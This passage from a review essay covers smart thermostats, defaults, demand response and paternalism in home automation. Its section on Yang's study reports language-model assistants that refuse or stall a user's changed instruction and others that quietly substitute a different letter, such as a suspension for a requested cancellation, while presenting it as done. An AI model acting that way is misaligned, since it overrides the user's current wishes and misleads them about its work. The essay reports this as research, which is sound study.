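| Spent from the £100 | £55 | £55 | £30 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, even though the manual group changed the temperature nearly three times as often as the direct-learning group. This is weak evidence that the designs led to similar behaviour, because each group had only ten households, which varied enormously.

In interviews with 26 of the households, everyone said they were happy for the thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf, and most felt in control. One man was happy for it to take over "as long as it's very straightforward for me to override". He had the manual thermostat, so he had told it what to do at each price and was delegating only the work of doing it. His remark is therefore not direct support for learning systems, though people often take such remarks that way.

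The few complaints came from the direct-learning group. One woman came home to a house that was far too hot, and another said she wanted the thermostat "to let me decide more and not decide for me all the time". Both learning designs used only the price. People also cared whether they were at home, cooking or about to shower, so the software's p was lower than it needed to be.

People also seem to have learned less about the system when they had the more convenient override. More people in the indirect-learning group wrongly thought that the thermostat was learning the times of day when they changed the temperature. Two of those who made this mistake were computer science PhD students, while an antiques dealer with the direct-learning thermostat correctly described how it matched temperatures to prices. Alan and colleagues suggest that people understood the direct-learning thermostat better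 because they saw the results of its learning immediately. However, its override didn't do quite what people told it to do.

### Letting people choose how much to delegate

Several of the same researchers had already tested an app that chose a household's electricity tariff for the next day (*Tariff Agent*, Alan, Costanza and colleagues, 2015). People could set it to suggest a tariff, to switch semi-autonomously or to switch on its own, and could change the setting whenever they liked. Ten people used it for two weeks, with a £30 budget that worked like the one in the heating trial, and 12 used a later version for six weeks.

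Choosing a tariff was difficult enough to make delegation tempting. One tariff charged a flat 15p per unit (kilowatt-hour). Three others charged a low rate for electricity that the wind supplied and a high rate for the rest: 3p and 23p, 8p and 18p, or 10p and 16p. If wind covered exactly half of a household's use, all three averaged 13p per unit. The tariff with the widest gap between rates was cheapest if wind covered more than half, the one with the narrowest gap if it covered between a sixth and a half, and the flat rate if it covered less than a sixth. In the two-week study, the app had to estimate the next day's wind and assumed that the household would use as much electricity as it had the day before, unless somebody entered a better forecast.

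Most people kept using the app even though it made mistakes. Some willingly let it switch automatically, though people also wanted to stay in control. When it chose badly, they tended to hold themselves responsible, since they had decided how much to delegate. They may have regarded the decisions as their own. An adjustable setting may also shift the blame for a poor forecast from the software to its user, which would benefit the manufacturer.

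The stakes were low. A household using 10 units a day that ended up on the riskiest tariff on a windless day lost 80p compared with the flat rate, and could switch again the next day. Under the asking rule, such a small W favours acting unasked. People might delegate much less readily if a mistake left a baby in a cold house. The researchers also recruited few participants, through personal contacts and word of mouth, and half of those in the two-week study belonged to the university.

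### Turning down the fastest option

In *Connecting Home*, Schenkluhn, Kiss and colleagues (2024) measured how people felt about different amounts of help with the same task. In a laboratory furnished as an open-plan flat, 28 people aged 19 to 64 each wore a headset that overlays controls on the real room. They told the system where 50 lights and four loudspeakers were, so that they could later operate a lamp by looking at it. Each person tried three methods of entering the locations, in varying order.

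In the manual method, people placed a virtual sphere on each device and finished about 21 of the 54 in the 12 minutes allowed. In the semi-automatic method, a light flashed until the person had looked at it for two seconds, and the system then recorded its position. After each device, people could continue one at a time or have all the remaining lights flash together. In the automatic method, everything flashed and sounded at once, and the whole process took 25 seconds.

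Of the 28 participants, 27 rated the automatic method the most efficient, but only six preferred it. Twenty-one preferred the semi-automatic method and one preferred the manual. On average, people felt most in control with the semi-automatic method, which scored 1.26 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.99 for the manual method and 0.88 for the automatic. The manual method was also much more tiring than the other two, which were about equally easy.

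How people used the semi-automatic method is at least as informative as the ratings. Fifteen people set up a single light and then had all the others flash together, apparently to see the system work once before trusting it with the rest. Nine people also said they would like to adjust the positions after an automatic setup.

Part of the preference may have been unrelated to control. Sixteen people described the experience as overwhelming, especially the automatic method, but 54 devices flashing and sounding at once would overwhelm many people who are happy to delegate. The researchers also faked much of the automation, using positions they had recorded beforehand, so nobody saw it fail. And people set up a home once but adjust it every day, so someone who enjoys walking round the flat looking at lamps on the first day may not want to approve the bedtime lighting every night.

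### Assistants that learn when to interrupt

An assistant that can speak up at any moment, about anything, has to decide whether to ask the user far more often than a thermostat does. Researchers have begun to train assistants to make this decision differently for each person, and much of the training and testing has used simulated people.

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 play 1,000 Americans with invented backgrounds that matched census statistics. Each simulated person went through a week of activities, reacted to an assistant's suggestions and explained what would have been better. Some preferences concerned how much the assistant may do alone, such as "Always ask before purchases over $50", which is the asking rule with price in place of W. The researchers used about 100,000 of these reactions to train a model small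 enough to run on a phone. The model then adapts to its owner from feedback. It treats an ignored suggestion as a sign that something was wrong, whereas a thermostat that learns from untouched settings would treat silence as approval.

In tests on simulated people, the untrained model's choice to speak or stay silent matched what the person wanted 14% of the time. Training raised this to 82%, and adapting to the individual raised it to about 88%. But GPT-4.1 again played the simulated people. The score fell to 40% when Llama-3.1-70B played them and to 55% when Claude Sonnet 4 did. Much of the success therefore came from fitting the way GPT-4.1 simulates people.

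Xuan and colleagues also tested the assistant on 34 real people, who read illustrated stories about everyday situations. Participants preferred the personalised assistant's reply to an ordinary assistant's in 62% of comparisons. They disliked suggestions that came too early or too late, and liked assistants that asked before acting. This supports asking, but is weak evidence about personalisation, because the preferences behind the replies belonged to simulated people whom the participants knew nothing about. In a second part, the same 34 people rated an assistant that adapted to their feedback above one that did not, but the study compared three versions, and the groups were too small to do more than describe the results.

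The best test on real people used a computer assistant rather than a smart home. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built Coco, which watches a person's screen and decides when to offer help. If Coco learned only from whether people accepted its offers, it could avoid rejection by offering less and less, and it would then get too little feedback to recover. So it also looks back for missed chances, when it offered no help and the person then got stuck, repeated the same step or asked for help.

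Ten people used Coco in their everyday work for a week. The researchers scored it from 0 to 1, rewarding offers of help that people wanted and penalising unwelcome ones. The average score rose from 0.20 to 0.52. On the first day, six of the ten got no suggestions they found helpful, but all six did later. The scores are probably too high, because they count a missed chance to help only if the person explicitly asked for help. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the rise could come from people getting used to Coco.

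Shao and colleagues tested this kind of learning in a separate benchmark on four simulated people. With one of the models they tested, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.81 for a simulated person who was eager for help and from 0.04 to 0.52 for one who wanted as much automation as possible, but stayed at 0.39 for one who wanted help only when stuck. The average false alarm rate across the four rose from about 5% to 25%. Learning made the assistant more active, which suited the people who already wanted that, but an average score over all users would hide the lack of benefit to someone who mostly wants to be left alone. The researchers recommend letting people inspect, correct and reset what such an assistant has learned.

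After their workshops, Gonzalez and colleagues gave 12 people tasks to do with a robotic wall that a hidden person was operating. They concluded that people want to feel in control of such a wall but also expect it to pick up on things they don't say. A wall that acted only on explicit commands would therefore keep people in control but disappoint them.

### Explanations that inform and explanations that discourage

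An explanation can help people decide whether to override a device, or it can persuade them not to. In the British heating trial, one of the best-liked features was an estimate of heating costs for the next 30 days. It updated as people adjusted the settings, and they used it to try out choices before saving them. It didn't recommend a setting, and someone who cared more about warmth than money could see the cost and still turn the heating up.

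The explanations in FREEDOM, a British project on hybrid heat pumps, were instead meant "to stop users from fiddling with the system", as Stumpf, Skrebe and colleagues (2018) say openly in *Explaining smart heating systems to discourage fiddling with optimized behavior*. Hybrid systems switch between an electric heat pump and a gas boiler, and they suit demand response, which means cutting or shifting household electricity use when the grid is strained or power is expensive. A heat pump warms a house slowly, so it may start two hours before anyone gets up, which looks like a fault to people used to a boiler.

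In an earlier FREEDOM study, *An exploratory study to design constrained engagement in smart heating systems*, Skrebe and Stumpf (2017) took 14 people through five invented situations and sketched the app's screens with them. When the radiators were warm at five in the morning, nine people tried to stop the heating by lowering the target temperature. But all 14 accepted it when they understood that the system was heating early to avoid a period of high demand. Explanations helped less when the system switched the heating off during high demand and warned people that they would lose a £5 rebate if they overrode it three times in a month. Seven still wanted to override it. One participant said, "Everything can be forgiven if you have received an explanation," but others felt annoyed, and one felt punished.

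Stumpf and colleagues then tested written and graphical explanations on 60 people, in four groups of 15 that saw text, graphs, both or neither. Everybody went through five simulated heating situations. Explanations, especially written ones, improved people's actual understanding, as measured by what they wrote about the system. They had no significant effect on how well people thought they understood it, and the type of explanation made no difference to trust. Trust was strongly related to how well people thought they understood the system. If trust keeps people from adjusting the heating, a designer who wants fewer adjustments might do better to make people feel that they understand the system than to improve their actual understanding. But the correlation doesn't show which came first, and trusting a system may make people feel that they understand it.

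Explanations also changed what people paid attention to. People without one cared more about whether the system was predictable, while people with one considered what it was doing and whether they agreed. This is a gain in control, even if it was not the project's purpose. The prototype's written explanation gave the time the house would take to warm up and the information behind the decision, and had a button for editing the schedule, all of which a person could use to object.

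The engineers have a reasonable case for discouraging some adjustments. Two of the 14 people in the earlier study would have turned the thermostat up to its maximum to warm the house faster, which doesn't work. Someone who stops doing this after reading an explanation loses nothing. But a drop in adjustments doesn't show whether people stopped making a mistake or gave up a sensible objection, and neither FREEDOM study tested the difference. Researchers could test it by showing people explanations both when the system is right and when it has made an error, such as heating the house for a family that has gone away. An explanation that supports control should reduce overrides when the system is right and increase them when it is wrong. If overrides fall in both cases, the explanation is only discouraging people from adjusting the heating.

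## Over-reliance on defaults and automated settings

Over-reliance means leaving more to a device than its performance or the user's interests justify. In their review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley treat it as a form of misuse that can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. A family that overrides its heating less often after reading an explanation may understand the system better, or may have stopped checking it.

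The definition covers two kinds of mistake. The first is relying too much on a device's performance, as Ben does if he uses a motion sensor to check whether the nursery is empty, since it could miss a sleeping baby who hardly moves. The second is relying too much on a device's settings, even when the device works perfectly. For example, his thermostat might follow a factory schedule that heats the house all day while everyone is out, and the family would pay for the wasted gas.

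Reasonable delegation can look like over-reliance from outside. When Ana's uncle Leo lets the house close his curtains, he knows what it does and can tell it to do something else. If Ana turns the dial down every night out of habit, she isn't over-relying on the device, because she leaves nothing to it. Nor is she over-relying on it if she never touches the schedule and it suits her. A fair test is whether people would still leave a task to the device if they knew how well it performs and what else they could choose, and usage records can't show that.

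### Experiments with the starting temperature

Researchers can test for over-reliance on a default by changing it and seeing who overrides it. Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) did this in *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, an experiment in an OECD office building during a winter heating season. They randomly varied the thermostats' defaults and recorded the settings that employees chose over six weeks.

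Lowering the default by 1°C lowered the chosen setting by 0.38°C on average, so employees reversed about three-fifths of the cut. Brown and colleagues attribute 65% of the effect, or about a quarter of a degree, to the employees' behaviour. The rest was presumably mechanical, since the thermostats had a maximum setting. Lowering the default by 2°C reduced the chosen setting by less than lowering it by 1°C did. The default had less effect on people who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment. According to an earlier working-paper version, there was no sign that people who shared an office behaved differently from people who had their own.

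Nelson-Poteet's (2025) master's thesis, *Nudgeable, to a Degree*, describes a larger experiment in 566 rooms at the University of Delaware, most of which housed two students. The system heated a room below 72°F (22°C) and cooled it above 75°F (24°C), and students could use the wall thermostat to move both limits up or down by up to 3°F (1.7°C). For four weeks in autumn 2024, university staff reset the thermostats remotely at about six in the morning, without telling the students. In some rooms, they lowered the default by the full 3°F from the first week. In others, they started at zero and lowered it by 1°F a week. The resets took place either every weekday or only on Tuesdays and Thursdays. In the control rooms, staff set the adjustment to zero once and then left the thermostats alone.

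By the fourth week, the default had been lowered by 3°F in all the treated rooms, and between 78% and 86% of those rooms stayed at that setting all week. Students in the control rooms had lowered their setting by 1.7°F on average. Two weeks after the resets stopped, the setting in the treated rooms was still down by at least 2.5°F.

The clearest evidence comes from the rooms where the default was cut gradually and the thermostat was reset every weekday. Their average setting was down 0.4°F in the first week and 2.9°F in the fourth. This suggests that students didn't leave a setting alone because they liked it, since their preferred temperature would have had to fall by 2.5°F in three weeks, in step with the default.

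Room temperatures changed much less than the settings, however. By the fourth week, the treated rooms were only about half a degree Fahrenheit (0.3°C) cooler than the control rooms, because most rooms stopped cooling at around 71°F. Many students probably felt no difference. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people leave a thermostat setting alone, but much weaker evidence that they tolerate a cold room.

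Some students didn't think they had a choice. Of the 235 who answered a survey afterwards, 24% had not known how to adjust their thermostat, and 27% believed it was broken. Staff checked the thermostats and found none broken. One student in the pilot study had tried the thermostat once, but "it didn't work, so I never did so again." The system could easily give that impression. If a room is at 73°F, a student who turns the thermostat up by 1°F hears nothing happen, because the room is still between the two limits. The resets may have strengthened the impression by undoing students' changes overnight. In the treated rooms, 30% of respondents thought their thermostat was broken, compared with 21% in the control rooms, though these groups are small and only a fifth of the students replied.

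### When people have to give a number

Defaults had very little effect in two experiments with hypothetical thermostats, which Ostrovksy, Szollosi and Szanto presented in a 2026 conference talk, *Nudges for People Who Think*. In the first, people chose a setting for a thermostat whose default ranged from 14°C to 32°C, and their choices showed no systematic relation to the default. They said they had thought mainly about comfort and cost, and many suspected a trick, especially when the default was extreme. In the second, the researchers gave a reason for the default, such as saving money, and the choices barely changed.

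*How to promote energy-saving attitudes with nudges* (Szántó, Szüle and Gáspár, 2025) found much the same with 266 students in Hungary. According to Corvinus University of Budapest's *Why information matters more than temperature rules* (2025), asking students to imagine that their home was set to 18°C by default made no meaningful difference to the temperature they chose. Reading a short note on safe indoor temperatures lowered their choice from 21.5°C to 20.5°C. Students who got both the note and the default chose a higher temperature than those who got only the note. The two studies share a researcher, so they are not fully independent.

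The results from imaginary and real thermostats seem to conflict because people were doing different things. A real default takes effect when people do nothing, which they may do because they don't notice the setting, put off changing it, think the thermostat is broken, or worry about a roommate. A questionnaire removes these reasons by making everyone write down a temperature. Most likely, defaults change the temperature people get far more than the temperature they want. The questionnaires can't prove this, because an imaginary choice has no consequences and a default of 32°C would make people suspicious. A better test would be to ask the students in the Delaware rooms for their preferred temperature before and after the default changed.

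### Nobody changed it, so they like it

People can leave a setting untouched for many reasons, so doing so does not by itself show that they are satisfied with it. Manufacturers and researchers are often tempted to infer satisfaction anyway, which would mean counting most of the Californian households that kept the factory schedules as satisfied customers. Each reason would need different evidence to confirm it, and Nelson-Poteet's survey covered several of them.

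| Why people may leave a setting alone | What would test it | What happened in Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| They like it | Ask them to pick a temperature with no starting value | Students in the control rooms moved 1.7°F below the starting value |
| They can't feel the difference | Vary the temperature unannounced and collect ratings | Treated and control rooms differed by only about 0.5°F |
| They don't know how to change it, or think it is broken | Show a random half how it works and count the changes | 24% had not known how; 27% thought it was broken |
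| Changing it is too much effort | Give a random half a phone app | More than four in five said they would adjust it more if it were easier |
| It doesn't occur to them | Send a neutral reminder | After a student completed the survey, 28% of rooms made a change |
| They take it as advice | Tell them that somebody picked the number at random | 54% saw it as the recommended temperature, but their rooms made nearly as many changes as the rest (3.3 against 3.7) |
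| They don't want to impose on others | Ask each person privately | 66% took other people's comfort into account |
| They feel guilty about using energy | Compare homes with clean and dirty heating | 20% considered the environment |

Nelson-Poteet concludes that effort, ignorance and concern for others were the main reasons students kept the default. The survey can't reliably rank these reasons, since students often gave several and were guessing about what they would do with an easier thermostat. The mix probably also varies between decisions. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports an experiment that randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as adding 50% to their savings would have done. The paper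 attributes this mainly to procrastination and the mental effort of thinking through the options. Procrastination should matter less with heating, because someone who turns up the thermostat feels the benefit within the hour.

If Ana leaves the thermostat alone, that is some evidence that she is satisfied with the temperature. If she knows how it works and still doesn't get up to change it, which would take ten seconds, the temperature can't be bothering her much. She would rather stay on the sofa at 20°C than get up to make it 21°C, and that isn't irrational. The inference fails if she thinks the dial does nothing, or if she is cold but leaves it alone because Ben worries about the bill. It is also weaker if a system undoes her change every morning, because she would have to get up and change it again every day.

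A small calculation shows how much silence is worth as evidence. Suppose that 60% of households like their setting and that 95% of these leave it alone. If 70% of the dissatisfied households also leave it alone, because they don't know how to change it or can't be bothered, the probability that a silent household is content is

(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.67

Knowing that a household left its settings untouched raises the estimated chance that it is satisfied only from 60% to 67%. If just 20% of dissatisfied households left their settings untouched, the same calculation would give 88%. A manufacturer that wants to learn from untouched settings should therefore first find out how often dissatisfied customers change them. It could set the heating of a few hundred volunteers to a temperature they had said they disliked and count how many changed it within a week.

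### Mistakes that nobody notices

People who leave a device alone can also miss its errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on complacency, where people check an automated system too little, and automation bias, where they follow its advice over better evidence. It found that complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. According to a summary of the review, both experts and beginners are prone to these errors, and simple practice doesn't prevent them.

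Much of this research concerns people such as pilots, whose job includes watching the machine. Nobody in a family has that job, and in the evening people are often busy with cooking and homework. Families should therefore be at least as likely to miss errors, though errors in home temperature are usually less serious than errors in altitude. One early Nest owner found out only afterwards that the air conditioning had cooled an empty house all day.

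Some inattention makes sense. Suppose that Ben's heating develops a fault about once every 50 weeks, that the fault costs the family 4 units of money or discomfort a week until he finds it, and that checking the app costs him 1 unit. If he checks every T weeks, a fault lasts T ÷ 2 weeks on average before he sees it, so the average weekly cost is

1 ÷ T + (1 ÷ 50) × 4 × (T ÷ 2)

This is lowest when T is 5, so he should check every five weeks. If the heating were four times as reliable, he should check every ten weeks. A more reliable device needs less checking, but it still needs some as long as some faults stay hidden. In practice, people may stop checking altogether once a device has worked well for a while. A device that clearly reported its own faults would make most checks unnecessary, but it can report only the faults it can detect. The older Nest couldn't report that the house was empty,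 because it had wrongly registered somebody as home.

### Know-how

A family that never sets its own heating may forget how to do it, or never learn. Evidence of forgetting in homes is thin, and surveys such as the one reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East measure people's fear of losing skills rather than any actual loss. Nelson-Poteet's survey gives better evidence that people may never learn. Of the students who replied, 76% had known how to adjust the thermostat in their own room, but only 28% had known how to adjust those in their building's shared lounges and study rooms, although these worked the same way. People seem to learn a control by using it, and few had used a thermostat they regarded as everybody's. One student wrote that because the space wasn't theirs alone, they shouldn't control it.

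Ana is in a similar position at home. The more smoothly Ben's thermostat runs, the less reason she has to learn about it. She loses nothing while it works and he is there. If he spends a month in hospital and the schedule needs changing, she and her son will have to learn then. They over-rely on Ben as well as on the thermostat. Having someone other than Ben run the heating for an occasional week would fix both problems, though it would mean a few chilly mornings.

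### Assistants that hold people to their past

An assistant that remembers what people have told it can create another kind of dependence, because people may leave it to carry out a decision without checking that it did. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied what language-model assistants do when a person changes their mind. Yang uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant, without permission, follows its accumulated understanding of a person instead of that person's current instruction.

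To test this, Yang had six models each hold ten rounds of conversation with a simulated executive about a senior employee the executive had removed. The executive then changed their mind and asked for a message such as an email offering the employee the job back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the message in only 4 of 45 runs and usually asked the executive to reconsider first, while GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. When five of the models got the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 messages, so the conversation caused the resistance.

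Some models complied in form only. In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies carried out the decision, while 36 were emails that announced a pause or delay instead and 45 withheld the email.

Yang then tested what people do with such a message. In an online study, 360 Americans imagined managing a $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to others. When another investor pulled out most of their money, all the participants decided to withdraw completely and asked for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies, and for 60 people it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. Although they could read the whole letter first, 45 of them (75%) sent it. They gave this assistant almost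 the same rating for how inclined it was to question their decision as one that obeyed (2.57 against 2.52 out of 7).

The 75% figure overstates how many people were misled. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend. Some may have got the idea from the letter, but 43% of the people with the obedient assistant also ended up preferring to suspend. The people most clearly misled were the 11 who still wanted to cancel but had sent a letter that didn't do so. They made up 18% of the group, which is still a lot given that they had just had the chance to read the letter.

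When the assistant openly resisted or questioned the request, between 47% and 60% of people sent a letter, compared with 88% when it obeyed, but every letter they sent was the one they had asked for. Asking permission to offer a view before writing the letter had a similar effect, since only 61% sent one. Yang concludes that an assistant should follow the current instruction, announce any important departure from it separately from the finished work, and save questions for decisions that warrant them.

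These studies did not involve homes, and the history came from one long conversation rather than months of stored memory. Domestic requests are also easier to check. If Ana asks for 23°C because she has flu, she will soon feel whether the room is warming up. But suppose she told the assistant in October to help the family save gas, and it now sets 21°C and replies that it has warmed the bedroom for her. With a fever, she would struggle to notice the difference. She would have no complaint if she had asked it in October to hold her to the savings plan whatever she said later. Yang describes a programmer who similarly told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, and was delighted when it later refused to. Ana never gave that permission, so the assistant should set 23°C and at most mention the gas.

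### Depending on a company's servers

Smart-home devices can lose automated functions when the company behind them ends support. On 25 October 2025, Google disconnected its apps from the first two generations of Nest Learning Thermostat, which date from 2011 to 2014. According to Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)*, owners could no longer change the heating from a phone, receive notifications or use the feature that adjusts the temperature when people leave or come home. The thermostats also stopped getting security updates and lost their link to Nest Protect, Google's smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, so the emergency shut-off stopped working.

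Google said the products' early hardware had made them increasingly difficult to update, and it offered owners in the United States and Canada a new model at nearly half price. Nobody lost their heating, because people could still set the temperature and schedule on the thermostat itself. Eleven to fourteen years is also a reasonable life for consumer electronics, though people whose older thermostats lasted decades may disagree. The most worrying loss is the emergency shut-off, because a family could go years without noticing it was gone and then need it.

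Five days earlier, an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, had disabled smart beds made by Eight Sleep. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that the outage began at about 3 a.m. on the US East Coast. Some beds were stuck with the heat on full and others in a sitting position. One woman unplugged hers. The beds had no offline mode, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, so owners could not fall back on a simpler control.

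According to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025), Eight Sleep's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised the same day and promised to make the beds outage-proof. By Tuesday, the company had begun to release an "outage mode". This was a good response, but a fix within two days suggests that the company could have built the feature before anybody needed it.

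The owners of the beds were not obviously careless. Several years of sleeping at the right temperature may be worth one bad night, and few of them could have known that the heating in their mattress depended on a data centre, though Eight Sleep knew. People can't judge how much to rely on a device if they can't find out what it depends on, so the manufacturer is partly responsible for this over-reliance.

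Ben can find out what depends on his home network by unplugging the router for an evening and asking everyone to turn up the heating, switch on the lights and lock the front door. Whatever stops working may also depend on somebody else's servers. The test won't cover safety features that run only in an emergency, so he would have to ask the manufacturer about those.

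## Paternalism and remote control: acting against a household's wish

A company that can control a thermostat through its servers can change the temperature against the wishes of somebody at home. Electricity companies already do this on hot afternoons. Families can do something similar to an older relative by fitting a cooker that switches itself off. Interference is paternalistic only when whoever interferes is trying to benefit the person whose wish they override. They may instead be trying to benefit somebody else, which needs a different justification, though people often call both paternalism.

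### Whose good

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets three conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*. The act must interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy, that person must not have consented, and the only reason for the act must be a belief that it will make them better off or promote their interests or values.

Suppose Ben locks the thermostat so that his son can't set it above 21°C. If he does it because his son sleeps badly in a hot room, he is acting paternalistically. If he does it to save gas, he isn't, although his son is just as cold. Ben may well have both reasons, and Dworkin asks whether the word "only" in his definition is too strict. One way to find out which reason matters is to ask whether Ben would keep the lock if gas were free.

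The son's age also matters, because a teenager is somewhere between a child and an adult. Dworkin cites John Stuart Mill's view that people who object to paternalism towards a child must justify their objection, whereas people who want to act paternalistically towards an adult of sound mind must justify doing so.

Spiekermann and Pallas (2006) named the machine version of paternalism in *Technology paternalism*. They worried that people might become subject to the autonomous actions of machines, and proposed a general "right for the last word". Rochi (2024) builds on their definition in *Essays on Technology Paternalism*, a dissertation at the University of Bamberg. Under this definition, a device is paternalistic if it acts on its own in what somebody claims is the user's interest, the user feels that this limits their freedom, and the user can't overrule it without losing some of its functions.

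The definition requires only a claim about the user's interest, and the claim may be false. A thermostat has no beliefs about anyone's welfare, so the reasons for overriding a user are those of whoever wrote its rules. Spiekermann and Pallas considered engineers, marketers and regulators in this role. Rochi gives the example of a smart speaker that won't play music as loudly as its owner likes because that might harm their ears. The manufacturer may have set this limit for the owner's good or to obey a law. A manufacturer could also present a rule as protection when its main purpose is to sell something.

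### Feeling patronised

Rochi developed a 16-item questionnaire to measure how people react to such devices, using interviews and two surveys with 608 people in all. The items cover whether a device restricts people, whether they can overrule it and whether it acts as if it knows what is good for them.

In the most useful study, 450 Germans read about an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner. Some read that it made decisions without telling its owner, allowed only minor changes through its app, and sent daily reports with tips on keeping the home clean. Others read a less controlling description. The more controlling version made people feel more patronised (3.5 against 2.2 on the scale) and raised their resistance to using the vacuum by about half a point. It also lowered their intention to use it by about a quarter of a point, but that drop could be due to chance.

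People who felt more patronised were much less inclined to use the vacuum cleaner and much more inclined to refuse it. However, Rochi randomly assigned only the descriptions, so people who already disliked the idea of a robot vacuum cleaner may have been quicker to find it patronising. Once the analysis allowed for these feelings, the controlling description was associated with slightly less resistance, so people may have liked having a machine that managed by itself.

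In another of the surveys, the link between feeling patronised and resisting was stronger among people who already owned a robot vacuum cleaner. Rochi suggests that they are used to being able to change its settings. If so, a company will probably cause more anger by taking control away from existing customers than by never offering it. But the respondents were reacting to descriptions of a product, and people who dislike a description may tolerate the device once it is running in their home.

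### The Ontario experiment

Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, recorded what households did when a thermostat departed from the temperatures they had set. They worked with ecobee in Ontario, where more than 90% of households pay electricity prices that vary by time of day. On summer weekdays, electricity is most expensive from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m.

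In 2019, ecobee introduced a set of features called Eco+. One of them cools the house a little before the electricity price rises, then raises the setpoint by 1°F to 4°F (0.6°C to 2.2°C) while the price is high. A slider from 1 to 5 controls how strongly it does this. The default is 4, and setting it to 1 effectively turns the feature off.

The researchers had data on 2,133 thermostats in homes that had owned one for at least a year. They had randomly chosen 1,319 of these homes to be invited to Eco+ in August; the other 814 were not invited. About 80% of the invited households signed up, but the price feature worked only for those that also named their electricity company and said they paid time-of-use prices, and only 367 did both. To estimate the effect on homes that used the feature, the researchers applied the same method as in the Californian thermostat trial.

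In those homes, the average setpoint rose by 1.68°F (0.9°C) during the six most expensive hours. The air conditioner ran for 44 minutes less over that period, a cut of 88%. Blonz and colleagues had no billing data, so they used the typical efficiency of air conditioners in Ontario to estimate a saving of C$0.22 to C$0.29 a day, or about C$20 to C$27 over the summer.

The measure of discomfort was the gap between the room's temperature and the household's usual temperature for that hour and weekday in July, counted only in hours when a sensor had detected somebody at home. During the most expensive hours, this gap grew by an average of 0.20°F to 0.25°F (a little over 0.1°C). Motion sensors can miss people who are sitting still, so the true figure may be higher.

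The average also doesn't show who was uncomfortable. The researchers split the households into three groups by how often somebody was home during the day. All three saved about the same amount of electricity, but only the group most often at home had a significant increase in discomfort, averaging 0.5°F to 0.6°F (0.3°C) between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. If Ben works at home and Ana doesn't, he has to sit through the extra heat for a saving they share.

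### Did they agree or just leave it alone?

Few households resisted the feature. Across the whole sample, people overrode their thermostats during the most expensive hours on about 5% of summer days. Of 1,151 households whose slider settings the researchers could follow until January 2020, 72% never changed their first setting. Another 7% later turned the slider down to 1, which 100 households had already chosen when they signed up.

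Blonz and colleagues argue that this is more than default bias, the tendency to keep whatever setting one is given. People evidently could override, since 1,649 of the 2,133 households did so at some point. They also had a reason to, because in data from the previous summer, the gap between the actual and the usual temperature climbed steeply just before an override. If people override when they are too hot, not doing so on other days suggests that they weren't too hot. Of the 318 households that moved the slider, 45% moved it up, accepting more discomfort for a larger saving.

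This is much better evidence of acceptance than the evidence from the Delaware dormitories, where many students thought their thermostats were broken. It shows that most people could put up with the warmth, but not that they wanted the slider at 4. Someone who is hot one afternoon will turn the thermostat down and may never think of the slider, which would change every afternoon. The average slider setting was just under 4, so the initial setting that most people kept may have been the company's choice.

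The slider records are also weaker evidence than they look. Most of the 1,151 households had apparently signed up for Eco+ without completing the steps that switched on the price feature, so they had less reason to adjust the slider. The air conditioning stopped in early October, so for the remaining three months the feature could not have made anyone too hot.

This uncertainty affects the price that Blonz and colleagues put on discomfort. They divide the daily saving by the extra discomfort and calculate that households that were often at home accepted a day that was 1°F warmer for C$0.37 to C$0.57. Mozer and colleagues had to make up a price for discomfort, whereas this one is based on behaviour. But households agreed to it only if they knew they were trading comfort for money. An experiment could settle this by starting half of the households at 2 and half at 4, as researchers have done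 with thermostat defaults in offices and dormitories. If both groups stayed near where they started, the price would depend on the default the company chose.

The feature was not paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, because people had signed up for it and could turn it off. The slider's starting position is closer to what Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler call a nudge, which makes a choice more likely without forbidding any option. They argue that some such influence is unavoidable, and a slider has to start somewhere, but ecobee could have started it in the middle or made people choose a number.

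### When the thermostat won't turn down

In August 2022, thousands of households in Colorado could not turn their thermostats down. They belonged to AC Rewards, a demand-response programme in which the electricity company Xcel Energy adjusts members' thermostats on the hottest days to relieve the grid. According to Boston 25 News, members received $100 for joining and $25 a year, and Xcel had never before locked the thermostats in the programme's six years.

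In Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, one Xcel customer said that his thermostat displayed a message that the temperature was locked when it was 90°F (32°C) outside. The thermostat stayed at 78°F or 79°F (26°C). He said that he could normally override such messages. Xcel confirmed that 22,000 customers had been locked out for hours. Some people reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C) on social media, though a weak air conditioner could also explain those.

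Xcel's vice-president, Emmett Romine, replied that the programme was voluntary and that customers had chosen it for the incentives. In Grabien's broadcast transcript, *Thousands of Xcel Customers Locked Out of Thermostats During 'Energy Emergency'*, the reporter summarised his view as being that members give up some control "for the greater good". Xcel wanted to keep the grid running for everybody, members included. This reason is not paternalist, because Xcel did not claim that a warm living room was good for the people in it.

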